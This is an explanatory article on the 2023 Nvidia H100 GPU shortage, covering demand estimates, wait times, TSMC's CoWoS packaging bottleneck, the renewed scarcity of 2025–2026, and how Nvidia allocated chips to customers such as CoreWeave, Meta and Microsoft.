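# The 2023 Nvidia H100 shortage and the division between "GPU-rich" and "GPU-poor"

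## The H100 and the surge in demand after ChatGPT

In 2023, companies building artificial intelligence wanted far more H100 chips than the American chip designer Nvidia could deliver. The H100 was then Nvidia's leading product for AI work. The shortage began within months of OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by late 2023 some buyers of H100 servers faced waits of up to a year. In August 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis coined the terms "GPU-rich", for the few firms with more than about 20,000 of Nvidia's top chips, and "GPU-poor", for those with far fewer. Nvidia published its revenue but not how many H100s each customer bought, so most other figures about the shortage come from market analysts or from industry insiders who spoke anonymously.

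### GPUs, training and inference

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations at the same time. Nvidia built its business on selling GPUs to video gamers, whose machines have to work out the colour of millions of pixels for every frame. AI models require similar work, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, which a GPU can split into thousands of small pieces and do in parallel. By mid-2023 most of the world's AI applications ran on GPUs, and most of those GPUs came from Nvidia, according to the Fortune article *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023).

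AI companies need GPUs for training and inference. In training, the developer runs a huge body of text or other data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. The number of chips this takes varies enormously. Pascal (2023), in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, a widely circulated post on the blog GPU Utils, put it at 384 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for the open model Falcon-40B and between 10,000 and 25,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time a user asks a question. It continues after training ends, for as long as people use the product, and its cost rises with the number of users.

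ChatGPT increased demand for GPUs for both inference and training. It reached 100 million users within two months of its release (Rappler, 2023), and serving each of them required inference. In VentureBeat's *Nvidia GPU shortage is top gossip of Silicon Valley*, Sid Sheth, head of the chip start-up d-Matrix, argued that no company's GPU capacity could have kept up with such a spike, because companies had built that capacity for training and graphics. Sheth had an interest in saying so, since he was developing a rival product for inference, but OpenAI's own troubles that spring fit his description. Meanwhile, other companies set out to train competing models. CRN's *Nvidia Stock Surges As Generative AI Frenzy Boosts Sales* reported that in May 2023 Nvidia forecast a jump in sales and attributed it to a "steep increase in demand" from generative AI and large language models, the text-producing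 systems behind ChatGPT.

### Why buyers wanted the H100, eight at a time

The H100, the successor to the A100, went into full production in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Pascal put it at about 2.3 times as fast as the A100 for training and 3.5 times as fast for inference, with both chips using 16-bit numbers. Nvidia advertised much larger gains in its technical description of the chip, "up to" 9 times faster training and 30 times faster inference on large language models. Those maximums depend partly on the H100's ability to switch to 8-bit numbers, which take less work to multiply. Pascal's figures compare the two chips on the same number format, so they are the safer guide to what a buyer in 2023 could expect from existing software.

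A server with eight H100s cost between $300,000 and $380,000, depending on its other parts, the seller's margin and the level of support. Nvidia's own-brand version, the DGX H100, cost $460,000, including $100,000 for a compulsory support contract. The people Pascal consulted disagreed about whether the H100 was good value. One researcher estimated that it did up to three times the work of an A100 for 1.5 to 2 times the cost. A cloud executive saw little difference in value for training, and thought a much cheaper Nvidia chip was enough for inference. Another executive replied that this had stopped being true once customers moved to larger open models. Nobody disputed that the H100 was faster, and for a start-up racing to release a model, a shorter training run could matter more than the price. Second-hand H100s were selling on eBay for $40,000 to $51,000, compared with an original retail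 price of about $33,000, according to *GPU Shortage Intensifies*, a report in the AI newsletter The Batch.

Buyers wanted the chips in groups because large models do not fit on one. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even running the model takes at least two GPUs that constantly pass results to each other. Training spreads the work over hundreds or thousands of GPUs, which have to combine their results repeatedly and sit idle if the connections are slow. Inside an eight-GPU server, Nvidia's own links carry this traffic. Between servers, most firms training language models wanted InfiniBand, a fast networking technology that Nvidia also sells. Pascal estimated that 70 to 80 percent of H100 demand was for the version that goes into these linked servers, and the rest was for simpler plug-in cards.

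In principle, a company could have bought GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD. One cloud executive said that getting AI software to work on them took perhaps two months, and that a company might lose its lead in the meantime. An engineer thought the delay was far shorter. A retired chip-industry professional questioned whether AMD had many chips to sell.

### OpenAI runs short

The shortage first appeared at the companies that rent out computing power. By April 2023, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were all limiting customers' access to GPUs, according to reporting by The Information summarised in IT Brew's *Major cloud providers can’t keep up with demand for AI hardware* (2023).

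OpenAI was also short of GPUs, despite its close partnership with Microsoft. On 16 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that the company was not trying to get people to use ChatGPT more. "Actually, we'd love it if they use it less," Altman said, because OpenAI did not have enough GPUs. He was arguing that OpenAI, which sold subscriptions and had no advertising business, had no motive to hook its users. Because the remark served that argument, it would be weak evidence of a shortage on its own.

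A more detailed account came from a private meeting in London later that month, where Altman spoke to about 20 developers. One of them, the start-up founder Raza Habib, wrote it up. In Habib (2023), in *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, the developers' main complaint is that OpenAI's service was slow and unreliable, and Altman blames most of this on the lack of GPUs. Several products were waiting for the same reason:

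- **Longer prompts.** Most GPT-4 users could give the model about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and few had access to the promised 32,000. In the standard design, the work of relating every token to every other grows with the square of the length, so a prompt four times as long needs sixteen times as much of that work.
- **Fine-tuning**, in which a customer trains an existing model further on its own data. OpenAI was not yet using methods that make this cheaper, so some of the strain came from its own engineering choices.
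- **Dedicated capacity**, a private copy of a model for customers willing to commit $100,000 in advance.
- **Image input**, which OpenAI had demonstrated in March and now put off until 2024, when it expected to have more GPUs.

Habib took the post down at OpenAI's request, and neither party responded to Fortune's request for comment, so the details rest on one attendee's notes. The notes are consistent with what Altman had just told the Senate publicly. In an interview that month, cited by Pascal, Altman also said that OpenAI was short of GPUs for both jobs but would choose more inference capacity if it had to pick. One would expect that preference from a company whose product had become popular faster than it could add hardware.

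### How many H100s did the industry want?

In August 2023 Pascal tried to put a number on the demand by guessing what each buyer might want and adding up the guesses.

| Buyer | H100s wanted |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50,000 |
| Inflection AI | 22,000 |
| Meta | 25,000 or 100,000 |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle's clouds, at 30,000 each | 120,000 |
| Smaller GPU clouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda | 100,000 |
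| Anthropic, Helsing, Mistral and Character, at 10,000 each | 40,000 |
| **Total** | **357,000 or 432,000** |

The items in Pascal's estimate add up to the published total of about 432,000 only if Meta wanted 100,000, a figure Pascal had heard privately. With Pascal's first figure for Meta, 25,000, they add up to 357,000.

Pascal called the numbers "total ballparks and guessing" and warned that they might be wildly overstated. OpenAI rented its GPUs from Microsoft, so chips that Microsoft bought for OpenAI could be counted under both companies. Many of the companies would also have spread their purchases over time. But Pascal left out Chinese companies, which wanted large numbers of the H800, a version of the chip for their market. The Batch cited a Financial Times report that four of them had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

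At about $35,000 each, the 432,000 H100s that buyers wanted would cost roughly $15 billion. Nvidia (2023) reported data-centre revenue of $4.28 billion for February to April 2023. At that rate, it would have needed more than ten months to supply them, even if it had sold nothing else to data centres.

Sales then rose. Pascal expected about $8 billion for the following quarter, and Nvidia (2023) reported $10.32 billion. In November, Nvidia (2023) reported $14.51 billion for the next quarter, which ended on 29 October. That was nearly as much as the entire list was worth. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's data-centre revenue also includes older chips and, as its *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* shows, networking equipment. The market research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia sold nearly half a million A100s and H100s combined that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million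 H100 AI GPUs in Q3*.

Omdia was still reporting waits of up to a year, although sales on that scale should have cleared most of the backlog if Pascal's figure had measured a fixed one. Either the estimate was too low, or customers kept planning larger purchases while Nvidia shipped more. The second explanation seems likely to account for a good part of the waits, given how far demand has grown since. Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter ending in July 2026, about six times the figure for autumn 2023.

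### How long was the wait?

Published estimates of the lead time, the wait between ordering hardware and receiving it, differ by a factor of two or more. Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months* reported that the investment bank UBS put the wait for an H100 at 8 to 11 months before it shortened.

| Estimate | What the buyer was waiting for | Wait |
|---|---|---|
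| Omdia | H100 servers | 36 to 52 weeks |
| UBS | H100 GPUs | 8 to 11 months |
| Pascal | A start-up's order for 5,000 H100s, in stages | 2,000 to 4,000 GPUs in 4 to 5 months, the rest by about 6 |

Omdia's range is roughly 8 to 12 months, so the first two estimates nearly agree, and Pascal's is the outlier. The type of product explains some of the variation in what buyers heard. Pascal wrote that lead times were "terrible" for eight-GPU servers but good for four-GPU servers, because hardly anyone wanted the smaller ones. But a start-up ordering 5,000 GPUs to train a language model would, like most buyers, have wanted eight-GPU servers.

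The sales channel probably mattered more. A company that wanted to own its servers usually ordered them from a manufacturer such as Dell, Lenovo or HPE, and Omdia found that these manufacturers could not get enough GPUs to fill their orders because most of the supply was going to the largest cloud companies. Start-ups mostly rented from a cloud provider, which had placed its order months before. Pascal had also heard, without confirmation, that an H100 took about six months to make, package and test. If so, a start-up that got most of its GPUs within five months was receiving chips that its provider had already ordered and that were in production when the start-up signed its contract.

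### Ordering early

Long waits gave companies a reason to order GPUs early. Suppose a firm expects to need 1,000 GPUs next summer. It can wait until spring to see whether its plans hold if delivery takes two months, but it has to order now if delivery takes ten. Its order then lengthens the queue, which gives other firms more reason to order early. A firm that expects to receive only half of what it orders may also order twice what it needs.

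Pascal reported that some companies were placing orders "even when they don't need them yet". An executive at a GPU cloud described a self-reinforcing cycle in which scarcity made GPUs look like protection against competitors, which encouraged hoarding and made GPUs scarcer. Inflated orders were still a risk the following February. In *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply* (Robison, 2024), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that the company tries to allocate its chips fairly and "to avoid allocating unnecessarily". Robison attributes this policy to the risk that customers who suspected favouritism might order more than they needed or turn to AMD.

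No one has shown how much of the 2023 demand was precautionary, and the direct testimony is anonymous. The possibility still affects how to read Pascal's total, because it counts the chips that companies might want, whether for immediate use or to keep in reserve.

### Nvidia's reply

Charlie Boyle, the Nvidia executive in charge of its DGX servers, rejected the word "shortage". He told VentureBeat that Nvidia was "building plenty" of GPUs and that much of the trouble at cloud providers arose because they had already sold their capacity to other customers. Large orders took longer, but Nvidia filled many of them. Boyle thought people would eventually separate the hype about a shortage from "the reality that somebody did bad planning".

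This concedes most of what the customers were saying. If cloud providers had sold their H100 capacity in advance, a start-up looking for a few thousand GPUs in August 2023 could not rent them, whether or not this was called a shortage. Boyle also spoke of "limited worldwide manufacturing". The charge of bad planning is partly fair to companies that ignored the warnings of early 2023, but few people had planned for ChatGPT, and Nvidia itself was hurrying to increase supply. Advising everyone to plan better also means advising them to order sooner, which had already made the queue longer.

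Boyle also said that what people called a GPU shortage was really a backlog of "some component on the board, not the GPU itself", but did not name the component. The retired chip-industry professional who spoke to Pascal said the bottleneck was in packaging, the step in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins each GPU to its memory.

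## Why packaging limited supply, and how scarcity eased and returned

TSMC's executives confirmed in the summer of 2023 that packaging was the bottleneck. The company could make H100 processors faster than it could join them to their memory using a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). It then expanded CoWoS capacity faster than it had promised, and waits for H100s shortened in early 2024. Two years later, the cost of renting an H100 was rising again, partly because newer chips were scarce.

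### From wafer to finished GPU

An H100 is a package of several pieces of silicon. The processor die, which does the calculations, sits at the centre and has an area of 814 mm². It is surrounded by six positions for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) report in *AI Capacity Constraints*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that five positions in the main server version hold working stacks of 16 gigabytes each, which gives the H100 its 80 gigabytes of memory. The sixth holds a blank piece of silicon that supports the structure. All seven pieces sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries signals between them. The interposer sits on a substrate, which connects the package to the server's circuit board.

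Production takes five steps. CoWoS is the last three, which Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, set out in detail.

1. TSMC makes the processor dies on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across, using a version of its 5-nanometre process.
2. A memory company, usually SK Hynix of South Korea, stacks eight layers of memory on a controller chip and connects them with vertical wires that run through the silicon.
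3. TSMC makes interposers on a separate wafer. It etches holes, fills them with copper and adds layers of fine wiring on top. The interposer has no transistors, so it does no computing.
4. TSMC places tested processors and memory stacks on the interposer wafer, bakes it to melt the solder, and fills the gaps with resin. It then grinds the back of the wafer down to about a tenth of a millimetre, which exposes the copper.
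5. TSMC cuts the wafer into individual packages and solders each one to a substrate.

### Why HBM needs an interposer

To produce each new token, a processor typically has to read most or all of a language model's parameters from memory, so a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting. HBM reduces the wait by sending data over many wires at once. Each stack has a 1,024-bit connection, 16 times as wide as an ordinary DDR5 memory module's, so an H100 with five stacks has 5,120 data lines between processor and memory. The wires are millimetres long instead of centimetres, which greatly reduces the energy needed to move each bit.

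The wires are too short and too close together for a circuit board or an ordinary substrate, but a silicon interposer can hold them because TSMC makes its wiring with techniques similar to those it uses for chips. The interposer has to extend under the processor and all the memory. Chip-making equipment can usually print at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) at a time, and the H100's processor nearly fills that area on its own, so TSMC prints the interposer in several adjoining sections.

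Nvidia also had to share the packaging lines. Almost all advanced AI chips used HBM, and almost all chips with HBM were packaged using CoWoS, including those from AMD, Google and Amazon.

### Spare processor capacity, tight packaging and memory

TSMC had plenty of spare capacity to make processors. Patel and colleagues reported that utilisation of its 5-nanometre lines had fallen below 70 percent because demand for PCs, smartphones and ordinary data-centre chips was weak. Nvidia took advantage of this by ordering H100 wafers well in advance. TSMC stored the part-finished wafers, in what the industry calls a die bank, until it had enough packaging capacity to complete them. The arrangement kept TSMC's lines busier and got Nvidia a slightly better price.

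TSMC's figures support the description of a slump. In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), TSMC forecast a fall of around 10 percent in its revenue for the year. AI processors for servers brought in only about 6 percent of its revenue, too little to make up for weakness elsewhere. The following year, the research group Epoch AI calculated that even the 2 million H100s then projected for 2024 would take only about 5 percent of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity.

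HBM was harder to get. SK Hynix had more than 95 percent of the market for HBM3, the generation used in most H100s. Samsung expected to start shipping it in the second half of 2023, and Micron was further behind. AI already accounted for most of the demand for both HBM and CoWoS, so the slump in phones and PCs freed up little of either. By the first quarter of 2023, AI companies had used up the remaining spare capacity.

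Patel and colleagues ranked CoWoS packaging as the main bottleneck and described the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as limited but growing. Outsiders can't easily check that ranking, and it may not have mattered much to buyers. Every H100 needed both, so if only packaging capacity had increased greatly, memory would soon have limited production.

### What TSMC told investors and reporters

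On TSMC's July earnings call, an analyst asked about the shortage of AI chips. C. C. Wei, the chief executive, replied that TSMC was finding it very hard to meet all of its customers' needs for packaging, especially CoWoS, but had no problem with the "front end", where it makes the processors. He expected some relief towards the end of 2024.

TSMC said its CoWoS capacity would double in 2024 compared with 2023. When asked on a call how much capacity the company was adding, Wei had answered "roughly probably 2x", which taken literally meant tripling the total. TSMC corrected the transcript after the call.

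In September, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told Nikkei, "It is the shortage of our CoWoS capacity," as Shilov (2023) reported in *TSMC*. TSMC was meeting about 80 percent of its customers' needs, and Liu thought the expansion would relieve the shortage in a year and a half. He blamed a sudden threefold rise in demand for CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023).

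Those two figures are hard to reconcile. If TSMC had been just able to meet demand before it tripled, and capacity had stayed the same, TSMC would have met only a third of the new demand. The tripling may therefore have included orders for later delivery.

The 80 percent figure also implies a shorter wait than buyers reported. If customers order 100 packages a month and TSMC delivers 80, the backlog after a year is 240 packages, or three months of output. UBS put the wait for an H100 at 8 to 11 months. Most likely, Liu meant the needs of TSMC's direct customers, such as Nvidia, across every type of chip that used CoWoS. The queue for H100 servers was separate and included precautionary orders, and Nvidia had little reason to pass all of those on to TSMC when it knew TSMC had no spare capacity.

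Other companies could not easily take over the work. Packaging specialists such as ASE and Amkor offered similar services but had to get their interposers from a chip manufacturer. Shilov also reported that analysts thought the financial risk deterred them. A mistake on an advanced package can waste several processors and memory stacks worth hundreds or thousands of dollars, instead of the one chip lost on a simple package, and the packagers' margins could not justify that risk. TSMC had opened a large packaging plant in Zhunan, Taiwan, in June 2023, with room for perhaps a million wafers a year, but it still had to install most of the equipment.

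### How many H100s could TSMC package?

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. In summer 2023 the trade publication 3D InCites relayed reports that capacity was 8,000 wafers a month and that Nvidia had booked 40 percent of it for the coming year. That would give Nvidia 3,200 wafers a month.

The number of H100s from each wafer depends on the size of the interposer. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the group's estimates of chip production, uses a standard size of 11 by 11 mm for an HBM stack. Six stacks and the processor cover about 1,540 mm², and the interposer has to be somewhat larger to leave gaps between them. Casas reported on the technology site Wccftech that an earlier TSMC interposer with room for six stacks measured about 1,700 mm².

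A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 41 interposers of 1,700 mm² if none of it went to waste. Some always does, because rectangles do not fill a circle. If each interposer measures 50 by 34 mm, 32 of them fit in straight rows inside a 3 mm margin. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of packages of this type survive the process. With 32 per wafer and 97 percent surviving, Nvidia's output works out as follows:

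| | Mid-2023 capacity | Capacity planned for the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers a month | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| Nvidia's share, at 40 percent | 3,200 | 4,400 |
| Finished packages a month | about 99,000 | about 137,000 |
| Finished packages a quarter | about 300,000 | about 410,000 |

The second column matches a July 2023 report by Patel and colleagues that Nvidia planned to ship more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. The match is partly luck, because the true number of H100s per wafer could be a few higher or lower, and Nvidia also used CoWoS for its older A100.

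Omdia's estimate that Nvidia sold nearly half a million A100s and H100s between August and October 2023 is harder to reconcile with these figures. Making that many would take about 5,400 wafers a month, two-thirds of the reported mid-2023 capacity. Nvidia may have had more than 40 percent of TSMC's capacity. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity* cited a DigiTimes report that put Nvidia's share at around half even after the planned expansion. TSMC may also have been expanding faster than the press knew, or Omdia's estimate may be too high.

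Some published estimates are much larger because they assume about 60 H100s per wafer. For example, 3DTested's *Nvidia reportedly selects Intel Foundry Services for GPU packaging production* converted 5,000 packaging wafers a month into 300,000 H100s, in what it called "back-of-the-napkin math". But 60 is roughly the number of H100 processor dies that fit on a wafer. Sixty of the larger interposers used in packaging would need at least 92,000 mm² of silicon, and a wafer has less than 71,000 mm². Using 60 for packaging therefore nearly doubles the estimate of Nvidia's output.

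### How the wait shortened in 2024

TSMC expanded much faster than it had said it would. The plans come from mid-2023 press reports, and the later estimates come from industry analysts, as collected by Epoch AI.

| Date | CoWoS wafers a month, as planned in mid-2023 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 11,000 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 14,500 to 20,000 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | no figure | 65,000 to 75,000 |

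Waits for H100s fell early in this expansion. Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them* put them at three to four months in February 2024. By April they were down to 8 to 12 weeks, according to Terence Liao, Dell's general manager in Taiwan, cited in Klotz's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*.

Patel and colleagues' forecasts were close. In July 2023 they expected H100s to be sold out until the first quarter of 2024, and later that month they expected GPU shortages to last through the second quarter. TSMC's later dates, late 2024 and early 2025, were for the end of the packaging shortage, and Liu was almost exactly right. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used 99 percent of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 83 percent in the second. H100 buyers could get their chips sooner even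 while the packaging lines were full, because the lines were producing far more. Nvidia's newer GPUs then used the added capacity.

Added packaging capacity probably accounts for over half of the drop in waiting time. Capacity rose from about 8,000 wafers a month in mid-2023 to between 13,000 and 16,000 by the end of the year. That increase alone would have cut a ten-month wait to five or six months, and the actual wait fell to three or four. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the queue stayed the same length and that Nvidia kept the same share of capacity.

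Easier renting helped some customers without adding any GPUs. Amazon's cloud business introduced a service that let customers book H100s for short periods, so a company that needed GPUs for a few weeks no longer had to buy them or rent them for a year. Several companies could also use the same machines in turn.

Faster deliveries also gave buyers less reason to order early. The Information found that some companies were reselling H100s or reducing their orders, since unused GPUs were expensive to keep and no longer hard to replace. This reversed the self-reinforcing cycle of 2023. Nobody published a count of the GPUs resold or orders cut, so the size of the effect is unknown.

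Demand was still strong, though. Tom's Hardware reported that H100 prices had not fallen and that companies training large language models, which needed tens of thousands of GPUs in one place, still faced delays of several months. Liao also said demand for AI servers was extremely high. But Klotz suggested that waits might disappear by the end of 2024 or sooner, and that Nvidia's largest customers should soon be able to get all the GPUs they needed.

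### Scarcity returns in 2026

H100 rents rose after October 2025, although most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling because Nvidia's next generation of GPUs, Blackwell, did more work for the money. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 percent, from a low of $1.70 an hour that month to $2.35 in March 2026. Half the providers SemiAnalysis approached for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, a version with more memory, had none left. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before.

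SemiAnalysis bases its price on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. It also arranges some GPU rentals and sells more detailed price data to investors. This gives it unusually direct knowledge of the market, but it also benefits when the market is busy. Its forecast that prices were more likely to rise than fall therefore deserves more caution than its record of past prices.

It attributed the increase mainly to inference. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was growing especially fast. Image and video generation added to the load. Memory prices had also risen to about four or five times what they were a year earlier. Server manufacturers raised prices by more than their costs had increased, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new data centres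 as a result. Others bought hardware early to avoid paying more later, which tightened supply and pushed prices up further. AI labs also renewed their existing H100 contracts, so few of those chips came back onto the market.

The limits on making new chips had moved since 2023. In the last quarter of 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used 97 percent of the world's HBM, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with 84 percent of CoWoS capacity. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis named TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers and memory as two of the biggest constraints. AI chips took only about 12 percent of advanced processor wafers in 2025, but they had less room to grow than in 2023, when the phone and PC slump had left TSMC's lines partly idle. The newer AI chips had to compete for 3-nanometre capacity with Apple, which probably used more of it than all four AI designers combined.

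Packaging also remained a problem. In June 2026, HotHardware's *Intel Foundry Challenges TSMC Dominance With Massive Google AI Chip Order* still described TSMC's packaging operations as under enormous pressure. Larger packages are part of the reason. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Reportedly Falls Short of GPU Demand* (2024) had warned that Blackwell's larger interposers would reduce the number of chips per wafer. By 2026, TrendForce reported, TSMC was mass-producing packages 5.5 times the largest area it can print at once. By area, at most 14 of those fit on a wafer, compared with 41 of the 1,700 mm² interposers, so the number of GPUs has grown more slowly than the number of wafers.

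Rent for the H100, which does not use 3-nanometre wafers, rose because customers who could not get newer GPUs turned to older ones. This was still happening in September 2026. The trading platform Ornn put the hourly cloud price of an H100 at $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24.

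The difference between that price and the $2.35 for March does not measure how much rents rose from spring to autumn. Customers who rent by the hour usually pay more than those who commit to a year, and Ornn's price had moved between the mid-$2 range and above $3 within 30 days. Both series do show rents rising.

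## Who got H100s in 2023, and how Nvidia chose

Nvidia could not fill every order for H100s in 2023, so it gave each large customer a share of the supply. Meta and Microsoft got the most. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud that had begun as a cryptocurrency miner, got H100s earlier than most of its far larger rivals. Nvidia says it allocates fairly, while people in the cloud business said it picked favourites. French and US competition authorities have spent years investigating Nvidia, but by late October 2026 neither had announced a finding.

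### How allocation reportedly worked

Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs* gives the fullest account, based mostly on anonymous executives at GPU clouds. Each cloud provider had a basic allocation and could get more by naming the company that would use the chips. If Microsoft asked for 10,000 H100s for general cloud use, they came out of its basic allocation, but Nvidia could supply 10,000 more requested for the start-up Inflection if it was keen on that company. Nvidia reportedly preferred well-known brands and start-ups with strong pedigrees. It also gave more to customers that placed bigger orders, paid more in advance and looked financially safe.

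Pascal also thought that Nvidia favoured clouds that were not designing rival chips, but labelled this "speculation, not hard facts". A cloud executive who agreed also called it speculation. Pascal later stated the preference as fact in the same post, without new evidence. Nvidia did have a motive, because Amazon and Google were already renting out their own AI chips, and some of that money might otherwise have gone to Nvidia.

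Nvidia describes a much simpler process. On its February 2024 earnings call, Huang explained why it held some chips back: "why allocate something when the data center's not ready", according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Nvidia agrees forecasts with its customers, then serves orders first in, first out, except that it may skip a customer whose data centre is unfinished. He also said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and does not raise prices when demand rises, though Pascal had written in 2023 that it was raising prices "to some extent".

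The two accounts are partly compatible. A queue that skips unfinished data centres favours operators that already have buildings and power, and a customer that pays early and orders a lot will do well in almost any queue. But giving a favoured start-up extra chips is inconsistent with first in, first out. Huang denied steering chips to small GPU clouds, yet in the same interview he said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help. Asked how both could be true, he talked about investment, saying that such companies come to Nvidia with a plan and some expertise and that Nvidia helps them get started. His answer does not settle whether they also got chips sooner.

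Competition authorities could settle the question, because they can demand internal documents. French investigators raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and their agency stressed that the raid did not mean Nvidia had broken the law, as Windows Central's *NVIDIA offices raided by competition authority of France* reported. In July 2026 the agency said it was nearing the end of its investigation, though it had not yet issued formal charges, according to The Next Web's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*. The agency's main concerns are developers' dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and Nvidia's investments in GPU clouds such as CoreWeave.

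The US inquiry is more directly about allocation. Justice Department officials have asked whether Nvidia offered larger allocations to customers that also bought Nvidia networking equipment and processors from the chip start-up Groq, according to a Reuters report relayed in Chinese by 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. The Groq part must concern conduct after 2023, since Nvidia did not make its deal with Groq until the end of 2025.

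### Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI

In late 2023 Omdia estimated that Meta and Microsoft had each bought as many as 150,000 H100s, and Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent 50,000 each. Tom's Hardware reported these figures under a headline about Nvidia's third-quarter sales, so they look like purchases from a single quarter.

The six figures almost certainly cover the whole year. They add up to 500,000, slightly more than Omdia's estimate of Nvidia's combined H100 and A100 sales for the quarter. If they covered only the quarter, nothing would have been left for CoreWeave, Dell or anyone else. TSMC also could not have packaged that many H100s in three months, if the mid-2023 reports of its capacity were roughly right.

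Meta used its GPUs itself, while Microsoft rented out many of its GPUs to OpenAI. Pascal guessed that Microsoft's cloud had between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s in August 2023 and that most of them were going to OpenAI. One anonymous source said that Microsoft was rationing GPUs to its own employees, who had to queue for them. Microsoft also rented GPUs from CoreWeave and accounted for 35 percent of CoreWeave's 2023 revenue, according to CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus. OpenAI was probably one of the largest users of H100s in the world, although it is not among Omdia's six buyers.

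Omdia's estimates also allow a rough test of the idea that Nvidia punished clouds for designing their own chips.

| Cloud | H100s bought in 2023 (Omdia) | H100s in August 2023 (Pascal) | Its own AI chips in mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 150,000 | 10,000 to 40,000 | In development |
| Google | 50,000 | About 25,000 | Available to rent |
| Amazon | 50,000 | No figure | Available to rent |
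| Oracle | 50,000 | Similar to Microsoft | None |

Oracle's cloud business was a small fraction of the size of Amazon's, so their equal purchases suggest that Oracle did unusually well. Microsoft, whose chip was not yet on the market, got three times as many H100s as Google. Both facts fit the theory, but differences in demand could also explain them. Google trained its models on its own chips and needed fewer H100s. Amazon and Google had also been slow to adopt InfiniBand networking, which made their clouds less attractive for training. Omdia counted what companies bought, not what they asked for, so its figures can't be used to determine whether Nvidia turned down a company's request or the company ordered fewer chips.

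### CoreWeave and borrowing against GPUs

CoreWeave is the best evidence that Nvidia favored some customers over others instead of filling orders in sequence. Pascal says it was the first cloud to offer H100s, in March 2023, because Nvidia gave it an early allocation. Microsoft announced a preview the same month, and Google followed in May. Pascal presumed that Nvidia wanted more competition among clouds and was also helping a company it had invested in. The second reason is less certain because CoreWeave didn't announce Nvidia's investment of about $100 million until April.

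Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, also sees a strategy. He argued in Sequoia Capital's interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that Huang funds small GPU clouds to create a "multipolar world". This would benefit Nvidia because dozens of small customers that depend on it have far less bargaining power than a few giant ones that design their own chips.

By August 2023 CoreWeave had bookings for 35,000 to 40,000 H100s. Pascal wrote that it "has more H100s than GCP" (Google's cloud), but that compares CoreWeave's bookings, mostly for H100s that were not yet running, with the roughly 25,000 that Google already had. *Nvidia's Ramp* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2023) describes the steps after TSMC finishes a chip. Foxconn mounts it on a module, Wistron joins eight modules into a baseboard, a server manufacturer builds the machine, and someone installs it in a data centre. In the paper's deliberately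 exaggerated example, Nvidia orders chips in March and CoreWeave rents them out in November.

Buying that many GPUs took far more money than CoreWeave had. In August 2023 it arranged to borrow up to $2.3 billion from lenders led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone, with its H100s as security. The loan worked roughly like this:

1. A customer signs a contract to rent a fixed number of GPUs for several years. It has to pay whether or not it uses them, and it usually pays part of the price in advance.
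2. CoreWeave puts the contract into a subsidiary that exists only for this purpose, which keeps the lenders' claim apart from CoreWeave's other debts.
3. The subsidiary buys the servers, and the lenders pay out the loan in instalments as it does so.
4. The customer pays the subsidiary, which covers its running costs and repays the lenders before it passes anything on to CoreWeave.
5. If the payments stop, the lenders can take over the subsidiary's contract and servers, and rent the GPUs to someone else or sell them.

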